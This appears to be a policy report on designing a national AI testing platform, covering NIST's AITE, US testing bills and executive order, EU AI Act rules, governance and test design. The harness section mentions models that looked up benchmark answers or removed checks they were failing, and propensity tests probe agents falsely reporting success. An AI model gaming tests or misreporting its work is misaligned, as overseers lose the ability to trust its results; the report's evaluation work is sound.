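# Designing a national or interagency testing platform for AI systems: minimum components and compatibility with risk-based compliance

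## What a public AI testing platform is

A public AI testing platform is a facility, run or backed by a government, that tests artificial intelligence, keeps the evidence and reports results that public bodies can use. It tests both models, which are trained networks such as those behind chatbots, and systems, which are the products that companies build around models for a particular use. A platform needs a computing environment, staff, test sets, a store of evidence, and rules on what the staff report and to whom.

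The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, began testing AI with automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and has since evaluated thousands of systems, according to its *SI measurement and evaluation*. (NIST now often writes "SI", for super intelligence, where others write AI.) Huang (2022), in *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, argued for a federal testbed for the AI that agencies buy, because the United States had no uniform method or infrastructure for ensuring that such systems were secure and robust. In July 2026 NIST opened a small working platform, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), with three tests and results from a single model, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026).

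### The definition, and what it leaves out

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that four senators introduced in February 2026, defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism, "virtual or otherwise", equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of technologies, including AI systems. The testing should help people evaluate whether a technology works, whether they can trust and use it, and how well it performs. The bill would also set up a voluntary testbed programme.

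"Replicable" is the most important word in this definition, since a regulator will struggle to defend a result that nobody can repeat. "Virtual" is also useful because it allows a platform to be a set of existing laboratories with common rules and no building of its own. But a careful university laboratory would also satisfy this definition. For regulatory purposes, a platform is public if a public body is accountable for the results and someone needs them to make a decision.

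People easily confuse such a platform with a regulatory sandbox. In the EU's AI Act, whose definitions are in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a sandbox is a controlled framework in which a company develops, trains and tests an innovative system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The company and the authority first agree on a plan. Each participant has its own plan, so two companies can leave the same sandbox with results that nobody can compare. A platform could supply the tests that a sandbox uses, and there will soon be more sandboxes to supply: national authorities in the EU have until 2 August 2027 to set up at least one each, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. (Engineers use "sandbox" for something else, an isolated computing environment where an AI can run code without affecting anything outside.)

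A private audit is done under a contract in which the company being examined typically chooses and pays the auditor, agrees on the scope and receives the report. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for a clearinghouse that would assign auditors neutrally and handle their accreditation (formal confirmation that they are competent). A public platform may well hire private testers, but it differs from a private audit because the public body sets the questions and keeps the evidence.

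Leaderboards rank models by their scores on common tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) warns buyers that a model near the top of a leaderboard may still fail once a company combines it with its own data, filters and multi-step workflows. A ranking shows which model scored higher, but not whether either is good enough for the job. A platform can publish a leaderboard, as NIST plans to do for AITE, but only as one of its products.

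Certification ends with a decision on whether a product meets requirements. In the EU, authorities designate organisations called notified bodies to test, inspect and certify products, and a provider uses the CE mark to declare that its product conforms to the law. A testing platform can report measurements without making that decision, as NIST does. NIST tells readers in its *FAQs* on AITE not to treat its reports as endorsements of any product.

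### Four kinds of test, and two legal terms

Testing a system can reveal different failures from testing a model. The Singapore institute gives the example of hallucination. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a shop's chatbot may invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous product may process the wrong refund. Government testers agree that systems need testing, but UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported after a meeting of its international counterparts that the field had yet to settle on how to test them.

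A capability test measures what a model can do. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale published it through a partnership with CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026.

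A safeguard test checks whether the protections around a model hold when someone tries to break them. For example, testers might reword a forbidden request until the model complies. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) assigned this work to "red teamers", who look for bad outcomes and stress-test the safeguards.

Propensity evaluations measure what a model is likely to do when it could do otherwise. For example, they can test whether an agent (an AI that carries out tasks with tools) that fails to issue a refund admits the failure or reports success. Its capability score may be the same in either case.

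Measuring how an AI system performs in use requires human participants. ML Strategies, a Washington consultancy, described NIST's plans in 2024 for field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people would use an application over several sessions, under test or control conditions. A related design, the uplift study, measures how much better people do a task with AI than with another tool, such as an internet search.

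Mixing these kinds of test produces misleading scores. If a model refuses half the questions in a chemistry test, its low score may reflect its safeguards and reveal little about its knowledge of chemistry. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore advises testers to record whether the safeguards were on or off, and why. This guidance, from a group of government testing bodies, deals mainly with automatically scored capability tests and leaves safeguard tests, propensity tests and uplift studies for other documents. A new platform will therefore find the most ready-made advice for the tests that are easiest to automate.

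The tests connect to regulation partly through risk tiers, which are categories that set legal duties according to an AI system's use, capability, scale or developer. Software that screens job applicants, for instance, generally falls into the EU's "high-risk" tier, which brings the strictest duties short of a ban. Those duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including recruitment, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

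Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. The maker of the screening software would have to show how it governed its data, what documentation it keeps, how humans oversee the software and how accurate the software is. Of these, a platform's test most directly measures accuracy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists delays in technical standards and in national assessment arrangements among the reasons for amending the Act. Without those standards, a platform can measure a system's error rate but has no agreed European figure to compare it with.

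### One submission, from request to retest

Suppose that a benefits agency is thinking of buying a chatbot to answer claimants' questions.

The platform's intake office receives the request and records the exact product and version, who is asking, and what decision depends on the answer. AITE accepts two kinds of submissions. A model provider submits a model, while a data provider submits a dataset and a task, which NIST then uses to measure leading models. Both must accept a participation agreement, and NIST queues the models first come, first served. The benefits agency could in principle submit either its own file of real questions or the vendor's product.

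Test designers scope the test by turning a question too vague to measure, such as "Is the chatbot good enough?", into a construct, the specific capability or property that the test should capture. One example is the share of eligibility questions that the chatbot answers correctly under current rules. The designers also record what they have left out, such as questions in other languages, and choose a test battery, a fixed and versioned collection of tests. They should set the pass mark at this stage, before anyone has seen a score. The Singapore institute suggests naming some failures that are unacceptable however good the average is, and otherwise comparing the product with its earlier version, human staff or similar products. NIST has drafted a four-stage method for building such tailored assessments, called the TEVV-Athlon, as reported in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation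 Framework* (2026).

Next, the access team connects the chatbot to the testing environment. The team should use the chatbot as a claimant would, with the same filters, documents and memory, while keeping the test separate from live claims. Sensitive models or data may require a secure enclave, an isolated environment from which nobody can copy them. The platform also needs to protect its own test material. AITE uses sequestered data, which NIST withholds so that no developer can train a model on it. NIST handles both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a federal label for material that is sensitive but not classified.

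The test harness, the software that sends the model the questions and logs its answers, then runs the test. Sensible operators run a small batch first to catch faults. They may also need to do elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or tuning a model until the test shows what it can do. They should use different questions for this than for the final score. Somebody also has to read the transcripts, because models can raise their scores by cheating. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists cases of models that looked up benchmark answers online or removed the checks they were failing.

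The graders that score the results may be people, fixed rules or another AI model. If a model does the grading, staff need to compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample. The metric has to fit the task, and NIST's *AITE Overview* describes AITE's first three tests, which all use different ones. For the control of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that trap electrons), NIST uses mean squared error across 641 trials. For human genome variants, it uses the average error rate across 10,000 trials, and for recognising public safety events in images, a detection cost function across 3,000. A detection cost function gives separate weights to missed events and false alarms, so whoever sets the weights is making a policy choice. The benefits agency faces the same choice when it decides whether wrongly telling people they qualify is worse than wrongly telling them they don't.

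The evidence store keeps an evidence record, a file that links the result to the exact model, test, settings, logs and people involved. The record must also name the company that served the model, because the same underlying model can have materially different capabilities when run by different providers. A later tester who doesn't know which provider was used may never reproduce the score.

Reporting staff write up the result under the platform's rules. For AITE, NIST says it will publish the dataset, task, model name, metric, score and uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), describes the general aim as giving readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

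AI products change after they are tested. According to NIST, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so an assessment of GLM-5.2 covered the company's newest model for less than two months. A platform therefore needs a rule for when to retest and a staff member who watches for the events that trigger it. The rule could use the EU's legal term "substantial modification", which means a change after release that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, if the vendor lets the benefits chatbot file claims as well as explain them, the old result no longer covers the product.

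### The criterion for "minimum"

A component is necessary if an authority would be unable to rely on, repeat or act on a test result without it. The Senate bill's terms "rigorous" and "replicable" roughly cover the first two conditions. The third, being able to act on the result, comes from the platform's public purpose, and a technically excellent test can fail it more easily than the other two.

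If the test data is not protected, a high score may only show that the model was exposed to the questions before the test, so nobody can rely on it. Without an evidence record, nobody can repeat the run. Even a sound, repeatable result may be of no use to the agency that asked for it if it is not tied to a product version and a pending decision.

The criterion also does not require a platform to be large or have a public leaderboard, or to have a government-owned data centre if it can borrow secure computing. NIST hopes that AITE will grow to hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains, but a platform with one well-chosen test could meet the criterion for one decision. AITE itself would not meet the criterion for the benefits agency today. None of its three present tasks involves claimants, and NIST cautions that scores on them should not be expected to carry over to new tasks.

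A public testing platform must at least disclose its methods to whoever makes decisions based on its results, but it need not publish them to everyone. An agency can rely on a confidential result if it has access to the methods; otherwise it has to take the conclusion on trust. Some recent US testing work has been kept from the public. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 and had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the US testing centre had stopped publishing its research.

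### Who uses the results

Regulators have to decide whether an AI system meets legal requirements, and whether to demand a correction or take the system off the market. They need test results that will hold up if the company challenges them.

A purchasing agency decides whether to buy a product, which one, and on what conditions. NIST has announced an agreement between its testing centre and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's buying, to support evaluation during procurement. Buyers care far more about how well a model does their own task than about its general rank.

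Security agencies must decide whether a model creates a danger that calls for restrictions or defensive work, so the worst case matters more to them than the average. The remit described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of whether adversaries' systems contain backdoors.

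Developers decide whether to release a model and what to fix first. Researchers decide whether a test measures what its designers intended and whether a method deserves wider use. Both would like to see the individual questions a model got wrong, but a platform with sequestered data cannot freely share them, because a developer who has the questions can train the next model on them.

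## Who runs and pays for the platform

A government can have one office write a platform's tests, run them, decide what to do about the results and pay for the work, or it can divide these jobs. The choice affects what the platform can test and who will believe the results. The United States has working or proposed examples of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Who decides | Who pays |
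|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national institute | The institute | The institute, or agencies using its methods | The agency that needs the answer | Taxpayers, through the institute's budget |
| A hub for agency laboratories | The hub and the laboratories together | The laboratories | Each agency, for its own purposes | Each agency, or the hub by reimbursing the laboratories |
| A classified programme led by a security agency | Security and finance officials | Government staff, out of public view | The head of the security agency | Existing agency budgets |
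| Accredited private testers | The testers, to a public standard | The testers | The testers assess, and a public body licenses them | Developers |

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, figures in all four arrangements. It is an institute, has chaired a hub and contributes to the classified programme, and a draft bill in the House of Representatives would have it license private testers.

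### One national institute

With a single institute, one team writes the tests, runs them and keeps the records, so its methods can stay consistent across models. CAISI, which is part of NIST, works this way. It cannot approve or block a product, so other agencies decide what to do with its findings.

An institute can also write methods for others to use. In March 2026, the centre signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) to support USAi, a secure platform where federal agencies can experiment with and buy generative AI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) lists what the two will produce, including guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for agencies to measure its performance afterwards.

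This division would suit the benefits agency. Its staff know which wrong answers would cost claimants money, while CAISSI's staff know how to measure an error rate. But the agency would need people who can run an evaluation. Two agencies could also apply the same guideline so differently that their results can't be compared.

Funding is the institute's most obvious weakness. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An Associated Press report carried by ABC News put that at about one-eighth of the annual budget of the centre's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. If CAISSI can borrow experts and computers from other agencies, the difference in testing capacity is smaller than the budget gap suggests,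 but CAISSI would then depend on those agencies' priorities.

Members of Congress agree that the centre needs more money, though not on how much. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment raising it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre would need. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

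A broader draft that Obernolte wrote with Representative Lori Trahan, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would authorise $100 million a year for three years, Roll Call reported. It would also end the centre's authorities three years after enactment. The choice is therefore between $120 million over six years and $300 million over three. The larger sum would pay for more tests, but the three-year limit is awkward because other agencies may need to consult the centre's evidence long after a test. The limit would not help recruitment either.

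Concentrating the work in one office also means that trouble in that office can disrupt it. CAISSI's parent department hired a director for it in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director.

### A hub for agency laboratories

Few people at a measurement institute can judge whether a model's advice on enriching uranium is accurate. The Energy Department's national laboratories employ people who can, and much of the information needed to write such a test is classified. A hub coordinates this specialised work but leaves it with the institutions that have the expertise.

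The US version is a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024, with the department's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, as chair. The first members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to share expertise and infrastructure, develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments in fields such as nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security.

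A taskforce of this kind needs no new building and can start quickly, but its members can lose interest. Two Senate bills would establish the cooperation in law.

The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by five senators from both parties, is narrower. It would have NIST and the Energy Department run a pilot programme of testbeds for AI systems that federal agencies use. The Commerce and Energy departments would have 180 days to sign an agreement on sharing staff and facilities. Commerce would then have 90 days to appoint a working group of at most ten people, including members from companies and universities, and the group would have a year to publish a strategy for measurement standards. NIST would have to develop the testbeds within two years of enactment. If every step took all the time allowed, the strategy would be published after about 21 months, leaving NIST only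 three months to build the testbeds that are supposed to follow it. The bill provides no funding, and NIST would tell Congress what money and staff it needed only after the first demonstration.

Section 102 of the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, the U.S. Senate bill that defines a testbed, would require NIST and the Energy Department to set up a joint programme within a year of enactment, linking national laboratories, other federal laboratories and private companies. The two agencies would have to use existing solutions as far as practicable and develop tests that need high, medium and low amounts of computing. The programme would prioritise security, using classified testbeds where necessary for topics such as autonomous hacking and biological threats. Developers of foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) could submit them voluntarily. The programme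 would end after seven years, and the bill would give NIST no new enforcement powers.

Under section 104 of the bill, the Energy Department would supply computing, testbeds and expertise for reimbursement, unless officials granted a waiver, and Commerce could not spend the Energy Department's money. NIST's budget would therefore limit how much of the laboratories' expertise the platform could use. After a year, NIST would have to report the total value of these agreements, so Congress could see what the cooperation cost.

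The bill would allow only a company and NIST to access that company's confidential material. Read literally, this would exclude the national laboratory staff who are supposed to run many of the tests. The drafters presumably did not intend that, but a hub needs a rule that lets it share confidential material with whoever runs the tests.

*Article 84* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to create a hub of sorts by designating one or more "Union AI testing support structures". They would carry out testing tasks that an earlier EU product safety regulation created. They would also give independent technical advice to the Commission, the board of national representatives that helps apply the Act, and the market surveillance authorities that check products on sale. This would help small countries whose regulators can't afford their own AI laboratories. But Article 84 names no laboratory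 and sets no deadline or budget, so a regulator with a suspect product can't tell from the law which laboratory to contact.

### A classified programme led by a security agency

In June 2026 the Trump administration chose a different arrangement for the most capable models. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies had the same 60 days to create a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model qualifies, give agencies access for up to 30 days before sharing it more widely, and help choose "trusted partners" to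 receive it early. This part of the order mentions NIST only as one of the offices to consult.

The order also set several 30-day tasks, most of them about defending government networks. One of these created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Treasury. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, but does not test AI models. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the think tank CSIS linked the Treasury's leading role to concern about the financial sector, and questioned why offices with most of the government's cyber expertise had only consulting roles.

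According to the White House, the agencies met the 60-day deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House kept the framework secret and would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

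The order provided no new money for these tasks. The only cost it assigns to a particular department is that of publishing the order, which the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) pays. Everything else depends on available appropriations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported to Congress that this left unclear the resources for developing the benchmark and the roles of the organisations involved. The Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 money for its clearinghouse.

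Agencies that already have cleared staff and secure computers can start without waiting for Congress, which helps because developers release new models every few months. But NSA analysts who test models have less time for their other work. The Congressional Research Service also noted that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems an attractive target for attackers.

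The order rules out any mandatory licence, but people disagree about how voluntary the framework is in practice. The Congressional Research Service saw possible gaps in coverage: a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find a problem. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that the framework was voluntary in name only. The administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so a company might reasonably doubt it could refuse without consequences. The two criticisms may both be right, because informal pressure can push companies to take part without giving the government any legal means of filling the gaps.

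A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would legally require developers to take part, rather than rely on pressure. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would create a programme at the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. Developers who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would last seven years.

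Despite these penalties, a developer can comply with S. 2938 without its system having to pass any test. The developer must take part in testing and supply what the Energy Department requests, and it then receives a formal report on the risks. The department would use the results to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days of enactment. The bill leaves open who should decide whether a dangerous system may go on sale, and it authorises no funding. The senators introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee.

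Neither the order nor S. 2938 would help the benefits agency much. A classified measurement of a model's hacking ability does not indicate whether a chatbot explains eligibility rules correctly, and the agency's buyers might not have the clearance to read it.

### Accredited private testers

Under this arrangement, a public body licenses private organisations to examine developers and their models. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the draft by Obernolte and Trahan, calls them independent verification organisations. They would audit whether a developer had followed the law and assess whether its safety measures were adequate. CAISSI would license the organisations and analyse their reports.

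The draft's sponsors said that private organisations were "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator and could draw on the same innovation as the AI companies (Representative Lori Trahan, 2026). Using private verifiers would also move most of the cost off the public budget. Each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain at least one verifier, and CAISSI would collect licence fees on top of its appropriation.

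Under the draft, verifiers would accept a developer's risk reduction if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A laboratory can estimate how often a model helps with a dangerous request, but weighing that risk against the model's benefits to everyone else is a political judgement, and it would be odd to leave it mostly to a contractor.

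On 23 July 2026, six representatives introduced the part of the draft on the most advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, reports that only "very large" developers would need ongoing assessments by licensed verifiers under the bill. PolicyRisk, a similar service, puts the revenue threshold for that group at $5 billion, ten times the draft's figure, although smaller frontier developers would still undergo annual third-party audits. The Commerce Secretary, not the verifiers, would have the power to issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

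Fathom, an advocacy group that supports the bill, likes that verifiers would compete and improve their methods, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work did not hold up. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the easiest way for a verifier to win business may be to test less rigorously. The bill would counter this with conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office would monitor whether the market had enough verifiers. Revoking a licence works only after something has visibly gone wrong, and by then a catastrophe may already have happened.

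The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). All of these bills belong to the 119th Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed both chambers by then, so a platform planned today cannot count on the money or powers they propose.

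### Independence from companies and from politicians

A company can influence the people who test its product by choosing or paying them. Moving tests from private auditors to a public body addresses this but may give politicians more influence, which they can exert through appointments, budgets and reporting lines.

In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISSI, the US AI testing agency, to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. In November, ABC News reported that two former officials had told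 the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally.

Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, given its $10 million budget and a year of changing directors. But a testing body's findings are most useful when they are unwelcome to somebody powerful. If the White House has publicly praised a model and CAISSI then reports that it is safe, a foreign regulator or a rival company cannot easily tell whether the finding reflects the test results or pressure from the White House. CAISSI has also stopped publishing the research that might help them tell.

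A separate objection to the classified programme, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside would have the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The order's wording is a little less clear than this suggests. It gives the director the "determination" just after mentioning the threshold, but elsewhere has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies. The unpublished framework may divide the two jobs, but the objection stands as long as the framework stays secret, because outsiders cannot check.

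Mingyan Liu, who wrote the federation's proposal, would have outside assessors evaluate developers' models before agencies make their decisions. The Defense Department would choose the assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run under long-term government contracts. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Officials with security clearances would make the final decision, much as officials do when the government approves cloud services after a third-party assessment.

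Liu accepts that this would take extra time and resources but considers this manageable, because these centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Time looks like the harder constraint. Agencies have at most 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with trusted partners, so an assessor who needed ten days would leave them twenty, unless the two worked at the same time. The centres would be independent of the AI companies, but their main customer is the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so it would be harder for them to resist pressure from the department than to catch a technical error.

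The federation's earlier proposal for an auditing clearinghouse, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), focuses on companies' influence over their auditors. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the audits, but the clearinghouse would assign the auditors, so no auditor would have a reason to please a client in order to be hired again. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, prefer private auditors under public oversight partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. However, their clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a president who could pressure CAISSI could presumably pressure whoever assigned the auditors.

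The opt-in fee also makes the budget fragile. Companies that expect a bad audit have the most reason to stay out, which leaves the others to cover the fixed costs. A compulsory fee would solve this but would need an Act of Congress. With either fee, the clearinghouse would start slowly, because it would have to write its standards and accredit enough auditors before assigning any. The TEST AI Act allows two years just to develop testbeds within existing departments, and a new organisation is unlikely to be faster.

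Some improvements need neither a new organisation nor much money. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that parts of the NSA's benchmark should stay classified, but calls for an unclassified statement of which capabilities lead to designation, what standard of evidence applies and how the director decides. Liu similarly wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. If such rules were public, a developer who had not seen the secret test questions could still challenge a decision that departed from the rules.

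## What the tests cover

No public benchmark measures whether a benefits agency should buy a particular chatbot. That decision needs its own set of tests, and two official guides explain much of the work of building one. The first is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST opened for comment in January 2026 through *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The second, published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft and addresses third-party testers.

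### From a decision to a test

Designers start with the decision the tests will inform, because it determines how good the product has to be. Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to answer claimants without staff checking its answers. Princeton University researchers, in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), told NIST that an AI agent with 90% accuracy may be adequate when a person checks its work but inadequate when nobody does. If claimants ask 10,000 questions a week, 90% accuracy means 1,000 wrong answers a week.

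The designers then define the construct, and the network advises them to measure its components separately. The chatbot might get an eligibility question wrong because it does not know the rule, misreads the claimant's account of their income or adds up the income incorrectly. A single score would not help the vendor much, because each fault needs a different repair.

A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers meant it to measure. NIST lists this among the open problems of AI measurement, because people often claim that a model has a general ability, such as mathematical reasoning, when the benchmark measured something else. A multiple-choice quiz on benefit rules would have a similar fault, because claimants don't give the chatbot a list of answers to choose from. Such a quiz costs little to score, and automating the scoring can push designers towards whatever a machine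 can easily mark.

The designers could use real questions from claimants as the tasks, removing the names but leaving the spelling mistakes. Some questions should lack a fact that decides the case, so that the correct response is to ask for it or pass the claimant to a human.

The scoring rule determines which errors count most. An employer buying hiring software may care more about recall (the share of strong candidates the software selects) or precision (the share of selected candidates who are strong). Software that rejects almost everyone can have high precision but very low recall.

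The rule must also combine repeated attempts at the same task. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. This measure, called pass@20, is suitable when an attacker can keep trying. A claimant, however, usually asks once. If the chatbot answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the chance that five claimants who ask it all get the right answer is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

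A score also needs a baseline because without one, as the network points out, nobody can tell whether 10% on a test is strong or poor. The agency's own staff are the obvious comparison, provided that enough of them take the test and they have the same documents as the chatbot. If experienced staff get 88% right, a chatbot that gets 90% looks much better than it did without that comparison.

The network recommends preregistration after the designers have recorded the test's known limits. Testers would document and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they connect the model. This makes it harder to change the research question after a disappointing result.

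### Gaps in the two guides

Like the network's guidance, NIST's draft deals mainly with automated tests of capability. It covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. The Princeton researchers liked this structure but wanted much more on reliability, meaning whether an AI behaves consistently, copes with small changes, recognises when it is likely to fail, and fails harmlessly when it does.

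One study tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily from the models of early 2024 to those of late 2025, but reliability improved only marginally. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could make an agent fail. On a customer service benchmark, the most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds.

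Those models are now at least a year old and the benchmarks were few, so the figures are a poor guide to current products. The method is still useful, because two chatbots could both score 90% when one always fails on questions about self-employment and the other fails at random. The agency could buy the first and send self-employed claimants to a human, but it couldn't do the same with the second because it wouldn't know which claimants to send.

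The network's guidance has more specific advice on elicitation, but it assumes that testers will use existing tests and does not cover how to build new ones or how to interpret results. It also excludes assessments that need specialist expertise, and it refers readers to other sources, including NIST's draft, for tests of agents.

The benefits agency needs a new test and help interpreting it, so it would have to combine several documents. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft covers how to build tailored assessments, and the last part of AI 800-2 covers analysis. A separate draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers studies of human users. CAISSI released it on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. The agency would still have to set the pass mark itself.

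### A core, domain modules and deeper work

A platform that ran every test on every submission would soon have a queue of outdated models. It could instead give every submission a short core, add modules for particular domains and keep the most expensive work for higher risk tiers. A workable layout might look like this:

| Part of the battery | Which submissions | What testers measure | Baseline |
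|---|---|---|---|
| Core | All | Accuracy on the intended task, consistency across repeats and rewordings, common risks | The earlier version or the existing service |
| Employment | Software that screens or ranks applicants | Strong candidates missed, weak ones selected, differences between groups | Recruiters judging the same applications |
| Health | Products that inform care | Errors, weighted by the harm to patients | Clinicians with the same records |
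| Cyber | Highly capable models and agents | Success at attack and defence tasks on an isolated network | Human specialists with the same tools |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Highly capable models | Dangerous knowledge and the strength of safeguards | Novices with an internet search |
| Deeper work | Higher risk tiers | Agent tasks, adversarial testing, expert review, studies of human users | Depends on the study |

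Singapore's Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications, is a starting point for the common risks in the core. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes the kit, which covers hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Testers should be able to mark a risk as not applicable, since software that only answers yes or no cannot produce an abusive paragraph.

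The platform should assign the employment and health modules based on a product's purpose, and the cyber and misuse modules based on what the underlying model can do, whatever the product is for. It can test that model once and reuse the result for every product that runs the same version, but it should retest the safeguards in each product because vendors change them.

Deeper tests need more people. In an agent task, testers examine the steps the AI took as well as whether it succeeded. Expert reviewers judge answers, such as treatment plans, that can't be checked against a simple answer key.

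Studies of human users are slow, and new models can make their results outdated. In a 2025 laboratory study by Active Site, AI models did not give novices an advantage at biological work. One possible reason was that such work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get from experience. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had also frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A regulator who still cited the 2025 result as reassurance would therefore be relying partly on mistakes that newer models no longer make.

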